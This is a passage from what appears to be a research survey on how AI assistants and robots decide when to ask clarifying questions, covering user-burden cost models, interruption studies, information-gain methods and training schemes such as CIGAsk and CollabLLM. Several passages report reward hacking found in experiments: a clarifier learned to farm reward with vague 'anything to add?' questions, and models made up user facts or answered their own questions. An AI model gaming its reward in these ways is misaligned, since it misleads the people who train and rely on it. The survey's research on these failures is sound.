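PCP had the lowest average cost in every setting, though it tied with two other policies in one. The prices made the most difference when the manager was seldom available and searches were expensive. A search had a 24% chance of success. For an agent that has finished its other work, success would save 0.5 for the answer and 1 for each of four periods of waiting, so the expected saving is 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, less than the search costs. But if another agent is also waiting for the manager, success saves that agent four periods too, which raises the expected saving to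 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04 and makes the search worthwhile. The agents averaged 3.6 searches and 3.0 questions per set of tasks with the prices, compared with no searches and 4.0 questions without them.

The average saving from the prices in that setting was 11.2%, but it varied a lot between the ten sets because costs depended heavily on when the manager was free. The model's calculations predict a similar saving of 9.4%. The agents made no mistakes in any of the 640 supplier choices and always recognised whether a search had succeeded. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of coordination, but the policies, not the language model, decided when to ask.

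### Assumptions about answers and availability

The model assumes that every answer is correct, whether it comes from the person or from a search. In practice, an old order may contain a delivery time that no longer applies, and an agent that trusts it would withdraw the question that could have exposed the error.

The agents also can't act on a guess and rely on being corrected if it's wrong, which was the best choice in the earlier example about the actor who played Santa. Wang and colleagues suggest adding this option, though the agents might then have to redo work.

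PCP requires estimates of how likely the records are to contain an answer, how likely a search is to find it, and how often the person is available. To test the effect of errors in these estimates, the researchers gave PCP wrong values in 144 of the four-task cases. Its average cost rose from 0.10% above optimal to at most 0.74% above, but in the worst case it was 10.3% above. When PCP underestimated the person's availability by 20 percentage points, the version without prices did better, at 0.53% above optimal. This makes sense because underestimating availability makes PCP overestimate the cost of every question.

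The assumption about when people answer is probably the least realistic. The model lets a person answer only one question per period, and it assumes that being available now doesn't make them more likely to be available in the next period. People often answer several questions in one sitting. If the manager in the pricing example answered both questions that way, the less urgent task would hardly wait, and the price of sharing would fall from 2 to almost nothing. PCP would then search too much and ask too little. The agents would do better to have their questions ready before the manager sits down.

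## What questions cost the person, and how reliable the answers are

The scheduling model in the previous section, in which Wang and colleagues charge separately for delay, notification and answering, takes those costs as known numbers and treats every answer as correct. In practice, someone has to measure or guess the costs, and people sometimes give wrong answers. User cost has four main parts:

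| Part | What it includes | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and answering | Understanding the question, deciding and replying | Time taken, or ratings of how hard the question is |
| Interruption and recovery | Leaving another task and getting back into it | Time on the other task, time until the person resumes it, ratings of stress and annoyance |
| Waiting | Delay while the question is open | Time until useful work resumes, weighted by urgency |
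| Loss of trust | Doubts that lead people to take over or stop using the assistant | Questionnaires, or how often people step in |

Many of the ratings come from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people score a task for mental demand, effort, frustration and so on.

### Why a count of questions misleads

Suppose one customer-service agent asks a customer to confirm the only order they have placed, and another proposes a replacement that only the customer can approve. Each has asked one question, but the first agent could have looked up the answer. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, use this contrast to argue against simply counting questions. They calculate the cost of each question as

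1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10),

where r is a score from 0 to 20 for how easy the question is to read and v is a score from 0 to 10 for how useful the answer should be. A language model assigns both scores. It gives a high v only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it and the user can supply it. If both questions above scored 18 for readability, and they scored 2 and 9 for usefulness, they would cost 1.9 and 1.2.

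Zhang and colleagues then showed people pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, the formula matched people's judgment of which conversation took more effort 75% of the time. The formula is therefore better than counting questions, which can't distinguish such pairs, but it doesn't account for what the person was doing when the question arrived.

Allowing agents only one to three questions per session cut the burden on the user by 36–73%, and the agents kept 86–94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers cut the burden by a further 13%.

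### What an interruption does to other work

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a personnel manager and answer three batches of 12 emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with a question. The questions in one batch were about personnel, like the emails, and those in the other were about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

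| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (up to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (up to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

Not counting the time spent on interruptions, people worked faster when they were repeatedly interrupted. They made no more errors, but they felt more stressed. A designer who measured only the time spent on the main task would conclude that the questions helped. Each batch took only about 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people could keep up this pace all day.

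A working paper, *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), reports the opposite pattern, in which interruptions made tasks take longer but didn't affect stress. The effect may depend on whether the task allows shortcuts, as email does.

Timing also matters. In *If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004), 25 people watched recordings of computer tasks and noted where one step ended and the next began. Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the breaks between steps that most viewers had noted, and the worst would be in the middle of a step. They then interrupted 16 students who were editing text, summarising a video or searching for a publication with a full-screen news item and a multiple-choice question.

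Annoyance was 56% higher and time pressure 55% higher when the program interrupted students at the predicted worst moments than at the best ones. Students also rated the program as 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. (The paper's introduction calls the 56% a reduction from worst to best, but a 56% rise corresponds to a 36% reduction.) Timing had no significant effect on how long students took to finish the task or return to it, though the program recorded the return only to the nearest second. In the video task, the pop-up at the worst moment also covered the video, which few real assistants would do.

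*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a newer five-day field study of programmers, supports the same conclusion. Developers engaged with 52% of the AI's suggestions when these came as they committed changes, which usually marks the end of a piece of work. They engaged with only 31% of the suggestions that came just after they had declined an AI edit, and dismissed 62%. But these were offers of help, which a developer can ignore more safely than a question that the agent's work depends on.

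Recovering from an interruption can take far longer than answering the question. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10–15 minutes for developers fixing bugs and 30–60 minutes for those working on architecture or security. If these figures are right, a question that takes 20 seconds to answer could use up an hour. According to research summarised in *Souffleur* (2026), people resume work sooner if they get a warning before the interruption or see a reminder of what they were doing.

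### When the answer may be wrong

In the pie example, "Which filling?" was worth 5 because Alice always named the filling she wanted. If she names it 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time, the question is worth 3. If she names it half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, the question is worth 0.25, less than the penalty of 1 for asking.

People are more likely to make mistakes when the options are nearly equal. The usual model of a fallible answerer gives the probability that someone picks option A over option B as

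P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R_A − R_B))),

where R_A and R_B are the values of the options to that person, and β is how accurately the person chooses. With equal options the answer is a coin toss. As A gets better, the probability of choosing it approaches 100%.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast its owner would like it to move, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 divides the range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two apart. To put numbers on this, suppose every ideal speed is equally likely, β is 1, and an option loses 1 point of value for each metre per second by which it misses the ideal:

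| Options (metres per second) | Chance that someone whose ideal is 2 picks the slower | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 | 55% | 0.007 |
| 4 or 6 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 2.5 or 7.5 | 99% | 0.74 |

If people never made mistakes, each question would yield one bit of information, but under this model the last question yields about a hundred times as much information as the first.

If the robot only had to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, a mistake would lose it at most 0.2. A mistake matters more when the robot uses the answer to draw conclusions about other speeds. If it treated the answer as reliable, it would rule out half the range, even though the answer is barely better than a random guess.

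The model covers only one kind of error. It doesn't account for people who misread a question, leave out a fact they know or haven't made up their minds.

### Choosing questions that people can answer

Bıyık and colleagues introduced a way to choose questions that accounts for the person's ability to answer, and later work, including that of Merker and colleagues, builds on it. A popular earlier method, volume removal, looks for the question that should eliminate the most candidate reward functions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, by this measure, asking someone to choose between two identical movements is an optimal question. Volume removal works in practice only because its search usually gets stuck before it finds that question.

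They used information gain instead, which they rewrite as

(uncertainty about the reply) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's goal).

The first term is large when the robot can't predict the reply, and the second is small when the person can answer confidently. For two identical movements, both terms are one bit, so the information gain is zero.

In the user study, 15 people answered questions in two simulations and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. In every task, each person answered 15 questions chosen by each method. They rated the information-gain questions as easier, and in the simulations they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

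In Bıyık and colleagues' method, the robot also subtracts each possible question's cost from its information gain, and stops asking when the result is negative for every question. They prove that this rule is optimal because information gain has diminishing returns, so if no single question is worth its cost now, a longer series won't be either. The value of information lacks this property, as the example of Ana and Ben showed, so the same rule can stop too early when the aim is a better action. The proof also considers only series of questions fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover cases where one answer reveals which later questions the person could answer well.

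The rule is also hard to apply because someone has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues tuned this number on 100 simulated users.

### Asking about what the teaching left unclear

A person who teaches a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the mug away from a laptop and forget about the people nearby. If the mug often passes close to someone, the robot may conclude that the teacher doesn't mind, and its first questions then have to undo that mistake. Merker and colleagues avoid this as follows:

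1. The robot sorts the aspects of the task into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. It uses the variation in the demonstrations to find the poorly taught ones, and a language model's reading of the task description to find the irrelevant ones.
2. It keeps what it has learned about the well-taught aspects, discards its conclusions about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have almost no effect on the reward.
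3. It picks the question with the largest information gain. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the poorly taught aspects, so the two movements it shows will differ in those.
4. It can also tell the person which aspects to focus on when they answer.

The largest gain over the standard method in any of the simulations was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene with a stove, when the demonstrations had neglected two aspects. The average gain over 20 configurations was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

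Twelve people then answered questions with and without the corrected belief, and with and without the advice on what to focus on. The correction and the advice each significantly improved the reward function that the robot learned, and each worked better with the other. The advice also made the questions easier and reduced the workload. But participants didn't significantly prefer it, and some disliked focusing on one aspect when they wanted to balance several. In simulations with one poorly taught aspect, the advice helped at first and then made results worse, because the answers contained no information about how to weigh that aspect against the others.

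The user study didn't test whether the robot can find the gaps by itself, because the researchers supplied the correct list. They also told participants what the robot should aim for, so nobody had to work out their own preferences.

Merker and colleagues compared the workload of choosing between two movements with that of guiding a robot's arm by hand, which a separate group had done. Choosing was far less physically demanding (3.8 against 31.7), but the overall workload wasn't significantly lower.

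### Requests for help and trust

A robot that asks for help may seem incompetent or aware of its limits. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studied this with a simulated robot that collects objects from shelves, some of them behind obstacles. The supervisor could leave the robot to work, take over, or help when it asked. The researchers used the behaviour of 33 people to estimate how each event changed trust, which they treated as a hidden state that is either high or low.

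A failure with an easy object turned high trust into low trust 71% of the time, and a success with a hard object restored low trust 64% of the time. Requests for help with easy objects had no estimated effect. Requests for help with hard objects restored low trust 13% of the time, but the stated uncertainty is 17 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero.

In a second experiment, the robot asked for help with hard objects unless it estimated at least a 73% probability that trust was high. The median score was 84, compared with 69 for a robot that never asked, and people rated the asking robot as more trustworthy afterwards. The researchers didn't test a robot that always asked for help with hard objects, so the benefit may have come from asking at all rather than from keeping track of trust.

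A trust questionnaire can also miss changes in behaviour. In *Is That Clear?*, 180 people used a language model for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Some of the model's recommendations broke a stated requirement. People who had first answered two clarifying questions did not report higher general trust in the model than the others, but they spent less time reviewing its recommendations and accepted more of the faulty ones.

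People who answered questions were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user would rather fit the lock themselves, then respect that preference but miss the one-week deadline. People who answered questions also received recommendations tailored to their answers, and those recommendations, rather than the questions, may have caused part of the overall effect. Either way, checking less is a disadvantage for the user that neither a count of questions nor a satisfaction survey would show.

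### Learning when a request is worth making

People also vary in how much their help achieves. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to account for this, using records of 134 simulated missions in which people sometimes guided it past obstacles. The robot learned to predict how much progress it would make alone and after help. It mostly asked for help when it predicted little progress alone, and asked more often when it predicted that help would work.

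Twenty people then supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor site, while they checked photographs of objects it had found. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot never asked for help. In another, it followed a fixed rule and asked for help when it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

| | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
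|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per session | 0 | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to help and progress | | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

Workload was highest when the robot made no requests, probably because people had to keep watching it in case it got stuck. Trust didn't differ significantly. The time from a request until the robot was exploring effectively again fell from 14 to 11 seconds, but that difference wasn't significant either.

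The robot's training had no separate penalty for taking up the supervisor's time. A request that led to help and progress earned more than six points however busy the supervisor was, compared with one point for an ordinary step of progress. The drop in requests therefore came from avoiding useless ones, not from taking the interruption into account.

### Who should set the cost?

Designers usually choose the number that represents a question's burden on the person. In Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, a robot asks when a question's estimated value exceeds a threshold, and the researchers choose the threshold that produces the number of questions they want. That threshold doesn't measure how much a question burdens anyone. A single number also won't suit everyone. Mark and colleagues found that two personality traits, openness to experience and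 a need for structure, predicted how quickly people finished interrupted work, although together they explained only 14% of the variation.

In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) give each form of feedback, such as approving an action or demonstrating a better one, its own cost and its own chance of getting a reply. But they assume that an expert has supplied these numbers or that the robot has learned them beforehand, and that they stay the same throughout the task.

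Zhang and colleagues report the reward and the cost separately and let the user decide how to weigh them. They also calculate the weight on cost at which two ways of asking are equally good. Suppose unlimited questions yield a reward of 0.50 at a cost of 5 units, and a limit of two questions yields 0.45 at a cost of 2. The limit is better for anyone who would give up more than about 0.017 (0.05/3) in reward to avoid one unit of cost.

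Users may find it hard to say how much a question would bother them, because they don't know what the assistant would have asked. They can also misjudge how interruptions affect them. Mark and colleagues cite an earlier field study in which people described interruptions related to their current work as helpful, but in their own experiment related questions caused about as much stress as unrelated ones. A limit on the number of questions also applies regardless of how important each one is, so someone who allows two won't get a third, even if it is about an allergy.

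The assistant can instead infer from a person's behaviour how much a question would burden them. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a system that holds back suggestions when a developer is typing rapidly or making many errors and corrections. People seem to like assistants that hold back in this way. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites a study of 65 people in which 90% preferred an assistant that responded to the developer's state, compared with 47% for a persistent one.

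The same behaviour can have different causes. A developer who makes many errors may be too busy for a question, or may be stuck and welcome one. Someone who dismisses a question may object to its timing or to its content. Someone who accepts a result at once may be satisfied, or may have stopped checking, as in *Is That Clear?*. If an assistant asks less after every dismissal, it gets fewer chances to detect that it misread the first one.

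## How models are trained to ask

Developers can train a language model to ask good questions, whereas REVOIR and Dong and colleagues' method leave the model unchanged and calculate the value of each question while the assistant is working. Ordinary training may discourage questions because it rewards replies that look complete.

### What a rater of single replies sees

In the usual form of RLHF, a rater reads a conversation and picks the better of two possible next replies, without seeing how the conversation would continue after either one. Training then makes the model more likely to write replies like the preferred one.

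Suppose someone asks for a pie recipe, and the model can either give a recipe for apple pie or ask "Which filling?" Using the earlier probabilities, half the raters want apple and value the apple recipe at 10, while the rest value it at 0, so its average rating is 5. Raters who judge only the immediate reply value the question at 0 because it contains no recipe. If they could answer the question and read the recipe that followed, the question's average rating would be 9, after subtracting 1 for the burden of answering, compared with 5 for the apple recipe.

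Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) offer this explanation as speculation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply was complete code that also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply asked about the user's preferences first. A language model rated the code as more helpful, although it was wrong for this user.

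*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) examined how training affects when a model asks for clarification. The researchers trained Mistral 7B in two stages and tested it at ten points in each. In every test, the model wrote the next message in real emotional-support conversations, and the researchers checked whether it asked for clarification where the human helper had. The first stage, in which the model imitated good replies, made no measurable difference. The second stage used pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and the longer it lasted, the less the model agreed with people about when to ask for clarification (a correlation of −0.78). Of the preferred replies, 13.8% contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Those preferences were synthetic, but agreement also fell in models trained on human ratings, by about 40% on average across clarifications,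 follow-up questions and acknowledgements.

The evidence on how often models ask is less consistent. In the models trained on human ratings, clarifications, follow-up questions and acknowledgements together became rarer, by an average of 7.0% or 12.1% depending on the training algorithm. But Mistral asked for clarification in 0.47% of its messages before preference training and 0.93% after it, a difference within the margin of error. People did so in 3.05% of theirs. Mistral already asked too rarely before preference training, so ratings of single replies can be only part of the cause. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) also attributes the problem to reward signals, because models often recognise that a query is ambiguous and then answer as if it weren't.

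### Rewarding what follows the question

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, scored questions by how much they helped with the later answer. GPT-4 invented 110 people, such as the owner of a small bistro in Brooklyn, and wrote an ideal reply for each person to each of many everyday requests. Training then went in rounds:

1. The model in training, a version of Mistral 7B, held ten conversations about each request with a second model that played the person. It asked up to three questions in each.
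2. The original version of the model calculated how probable the ideal reply was after each conversation, and the program kept the conversation with the highest probability.
3. The program fine-tuned the original model on the questions in that conversation and on a final reply that the model had written itself.

After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's on 72% of new tasks. Without the final replies in step 3, the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. When the researchers used GPT-4's ideal replies in their place, the model learned to make up facts about the user, because those replies contained details nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The model asked questions in every training conversation, so it learned what to ask but not when.

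Zhang and colleagues included the choice between asking and answering in training. They used factual questions for which human annotators had given several acceptable answers, and created one simulated user for each answer. For each factual question, a model wrote six clarifying questions and one direct answer. The simulated users replied to the clarifying questions, and the model then answered each user. A clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected, and the direct answer won ties. Training made the higher-scoring options more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

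The table shows how well the final answers matched the expected ones, out of 100:

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, questions scored as single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, questions scored by later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Choose whether to ask, scored by later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

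Scoring by later answers worked best with all three models. Scoring single replies also improved the questions with two of the three, so these scores can help in choosing between questions. They may still be bad for comparing a question with an answer, which this part of the experiment didn't test.

Learning when to ask was harder. The models in the last row asked on 56–61% of queries and did worse than the models that always asked. With Llama 2, asking on the same number of queries chosen at random would have scored 23.4, only 0.9 less than the trained model. Always asking helped even on queries with a single correct answer, where it raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3, possibly because the simulated user knew the expected answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining ones could still contain hints.

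Wu and colleagues extended the idea to whole conversations. Their program takes a possible reply, simulates the next few turns several times with GPT-4o-mini as the user, and gives the reply the average reward of the resulting conversations:

reward = task result − min(λ · length, 1) + judge's rating.

The task result might be whether the final code works. The second term penalises text that the user has to read or write, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The third term is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. Training then makes Llama-3.1-8B more likely to write the replies with higher rewards. In the text file example, this reward strongly favoured the question.

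The main trained version passed 13.0% of coding tests, compared with 11.0% for the same model prompted to ask questions. In mathematics it scored 16.5%, compared with 12.5%, and its edited documents were slightly closer to the target text. The 18.5% gain in task performance reported in the abstract is an average of relative improvements, and the absolute gains in coding and mathematics were two and four percentage points. The abstract also reports a 46.3% gain in interactivity, but training had rewarded engagement directly.

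### Giving each question its own reward

A single reward for a whole conversation doesn't identify which part of it deserves the credit. A model may ask a useless question and then guess correctly, and training will reinforce both. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, address this with a method called CIGAsk, which gives each question a reward of its own. The rewards in a conversation are

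F + 0.3 · IG (for each question) + bonus.

F measures how well the final answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1. IG, the *counterfactual information gain*, is

IG = log P(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer | same conversation without the reply).

A frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities P, and the program limits IG to between −0.5 and 2. If annotators labelled the query ambiguous, the bonus is +0.3 for asking and −0.3 for not asking. For a clear query, it is −0.3 for asking and 0 for answering directly.

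One query in the training domain was "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The accompanying table had figures for 2018 and 2019, and the user meant 2019. Suppose the frozen model gives the correct figure a probability of 30% at first and 90% once it knows the year. Three attempts at the task would then earn these rewards:

| | No question | "Could you provide more context?" | "Which period are you asking about?" |
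|---|---|---|---|
| User's reply | | Repeats the query | December 31, 2019 |
| Probability of the correct figure after the reply | | 30% | 90% |
| Reward for the question | | 0.3 × log(0.3/0.3) = 0 | 0.3 × log(0.9/0.3) = 0.33 |
| Final answer | Wrong, 0 | Wrong, 0 | Right, 1 |
| Bonus | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The bonus is the same for both questions, but their information gain differs. If the model had guessed 2019 without asking, it would have received full marks for its answer but lost 0.3.

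During training, the model makes five attempts at each query. The program compares each attempt's answer score and bonus with the group's average, and uses the difference to make everything the model wrote in that attempt more or less likely. It compares the rewards for questions separately and applies them only to the questions.

Li and colleagues tested CIGAsk on PACIFIC, a set of queries about financial reports, with Qwen2.5-7B as the model and GPT-4o as the user:

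| Version | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows questions | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Imitation of example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Rewarded for the final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Final answer and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Final answer and bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

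The bonus mainly affects how often the model asks questions, and information gain mainly affects how much those questions help. Without the bonus, about twice as many questions failed, often because the model wrote a plausible reply to its own question instead of waiting for the user.

Only about 16% of PACIFIC's queries are ambiguous, so in every hundred queries the full method would ask for clarification on 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones. About 60% of its questions would therefore be on clear queries. With Gemma-2-9B as the model, it asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and 3.1% of clear ones, which lowers the share of questions on clear queries to about 17%.

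Each of these results comes from a single training run, and some look erratic. With a bonus of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the answer score was 0.702, lower than with no bonus. Part of the full method's lead may therefore be due to chance.

Using a frozen copy of the model to supply the probabilities also seemed to help. When the model in training supplied them itself, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous queries. Li and colleagues attribute this to a standard that shifts whenever the model changes.

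### Information gain for agents that use tools

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used the model in training as the scorer, yet their rewards rose steadily. They trained a small separate model, the clarifier, to help agents that serve simulated shop and airline customers. After each action by the agent, such as looking up an order, the clarifier reads the conversation and either asks the customer something or stays silent. Its reward is

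R = (1/L) · [log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation)],

where the goal is a written description of everything the customer wants and L is its length in tokens. Silence earns 0.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange sneakers for a grey leather pair in size 10, using a gift card. If the clarifier asks whether the customer still wants that pair, the customer says yes. The average log probability falls from −3.26 to −3.32, and the question gets a reward of −0.05. If the clarifier asks how the customer wants to pay, the reply includes the gift card number, the average rises to −2.62, and the question gets a reward of 0.65. The customer also describes the old sneakers in that reply, so part of the reward may be for details the question didn't ask for.

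For each of 2,676 points in earlier conversations, the clarifier (Qwen3-1.7B) wrote several candidate questions, a simulated customer replied to each, and training favoured those with above-average rewards. The table gives the share of new tasks that one agent, Qwen3-8B, completed with different clarifiers:

| Clarifier | Shop (115 tasks) | Airline (50 tasks) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
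| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| None, but the customer explains everything at the start | 20% | 16% | 0 |

The clearest result is that questions fell from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. Success couldn't rise much, because the agent failed at least four fifths of the tasks even with full information. Deng and colleagues suggest that answering questions one at a time worked better for airline customers than explaining everything at once, but the difference between the success rates, 17.3% and 16%, is less than one task. Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task.

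Another of their comparisons suggests that these figures depend heavily on chance. When they trained a version without the subtraction, rewarding only the probability of the goal after the reply, success fell to 15.6% in the shop and 10.0% for the airline. But training compares candidate questions at the same point in the same conversation, so the amount subtracted is the same for all of them and should cancel out. The two versions should therefore have learned the same behaviour, unless they treated silence differently.

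### Questions asked to collect reward

In their first runs, Deng and colleagues used a very cooperative simulated customer. When the clarifier asked whether there was anything to add, the customer revealed the next part of its instructions. The clarifier soon asked little else, because these vague questions earned high rewards. The researchers then trained it with a stricter customer, who answered such questions with "No, that's all." CIGAsk's simulated user also refuses to elaborate when a question is vague. These rules stop models from earning rewards with vague questions, but they can also teach models never to ask whether there is anything else, which is sometimes useful with a real customer.

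Rewards based on the form of a question can be exploited in similar ways. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which trains a model to handle ambiguous questions about images, gives part of its reward for keywords, such as "country" or "law" when the ambiguity is cultural. A model could learn to include the word without asking anything useful, though there is no evidence that this one did. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), a judge checks each question against a list of the missing details. A question earns 1.0 if it covers all of them, 0.8 if it covers only some and −0.8 if it covers none, while answering too early earns −2.0. This is harder to exploit, but somebody has to prepare a list for every training task.

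A model can also overfit to one simulated user. When Andukuri and colleagues replaced the model that played the person, the 72% preference for the trained model's replies fell to 65% with one replacement and 62% with another. A poor simulated user can also make training less effective. With the small Qwen2.5-3B as the user, CIGAsk's answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. In a check of eight ambiguous queries, that user's replies matched its assigned intent only once. When asked which period it meant, for instance, it said the 2019 fiscal year instead of the first to second quarter. A good question then earns little or no reward, because the reply doesn't make the correct answer more probable.

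### A cost that can change after training

The clarifier's reward doesn't account for the burden on the user, so asking any question that makes the goal even slightly more probable earns more reward than not asking. CIGAsk penalises questions about clear queries, but the penalty is the same whether the user is driving or at a desk.

*Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) trained a program to answer questions about films. Its reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus a penalty between 0 and 2 if it asked for help. The program asked less as the penalty rose, and versions that knew more stopped asking at lower penalties. But the size of the penalty wasn't one of the program's inputs, so what it learned under one penalty wouldn't suit another.

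Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the costs in the model's prompt and varied them during training. The reward is

R = accuracy − α · (number of questions) − β · (words in the answer),

with accuracy from 0 to 100. One of their queries asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. Suppose the two are equally likely and covering both takes 20 extra words. Leaving aside the words that every answer needs, guessing scores 50, asking scores 100 − α, and covering both scores 100 − 20β. If α is 10 and β is 1, the model should ask. If α rises to 30, it should cover both, and if α is 60 and β is 3, it should guess.

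For each query and pair of costs, the program samples many conversations and finds the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across the query's possible meanings. It then trains the model on the best conversations that follow that sequence. Averaging over the meanings keeps a lucky guess from looking like a good strategy. The trained model adapted even to costs it hadn't seen in training, while models that were only told the costs in a prompt failed to adjust. Berant and colleagues leave open how an assistant would learn a particular user's costs. REVOIR can also change the cost without retraining. In the breakfast tests, it satisfied more preferences than a fine-tuned policy and asked fewer questions.

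### Real people and unfamiliar tasks

In 2016, Li and colleagues replaced the simulated teacher with paid workers in two of their film tasks. In one, the program's accuracy was 77% when it could ask the workers whether a fact was relevant, and 71% when it couldn't. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants, in conversations of at least eight turns. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. The third assistant, the untrained model with a prompt to ask questions, was the slowest, and one user complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". CollabLLM had a milder form of this problem, and one person had to repeat information they had already given. Writing suits this kind of assistant because questions can also help people decide what they want to say,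 so the study doesn't show whether people would welcome as many questions when booking a flight.

After training on coding, CollabLLM also asked more questions on a task it hadn't trained on, answering questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model. It also asked unnecessarily more often, on 27.7% of the clear questions, up from 9.6%. The clarifier trained on shop customers also helped with airline customers, raising the five agents' average success rate from 24.5% to 29.9%.

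CIGAsk may have the opposite problem, asking too rarely. Li and colleagues retrained it for two other sets of ambiguous queries, so its good results there don't show how it handles unfamiliar material. Without retraining, it asked for clarification on 5.6% of trivia questions and 9.4% of the questions in NQ Open, a collection of real Google searches. Li and colleagues describe this as conservative and targeted. But according to Zhang and colleagues, annotators in an earlier project judged about 56% of NQ Open's questions to be ambiguous, so the model probably missed many of them.

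## How well current systems ask

A test that only checks whether a model completed its task can't show whether the model asks well, because a lucky guess scores as high as a good question. To measure asking separately, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, calculated how much each missing fact matters and checked which facts the models found out. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, contains 43 planning tasks, such as routing deliveries, rostering nurses and blending candy. Each task has three roles:

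- The **agent** is the language model under test. It receives a short request and the organisation's records, which are incomplete or out of date. It can question the operator, run optimisation software and submit plans.
- The **operator** is a person or a language model with several facts that the records lack, for example that one driver has to be back early today.
- The **judge** is a program that scores each plan against the true situation. The best possible plan has a loss of 0, and an infeasible plan (one that nobody could carry out) has a loss of 1. A feasible plan that costs 20% more than the best one has a loss of 0.2.

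The operator answers specific questions, such as "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?", but not general ones, such as "Are there any other constraints?" The agent's main score comes from its initial plan. If the operator rejects that plan, the agent can revise it twice.

### What a missing fact is worth

Tang and colleagues measure the worth of a fact h by the worst-case regret of planning without it:

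regret(h) = min_x max{loss of plan x if h is false, loss of plan x if h is true}.

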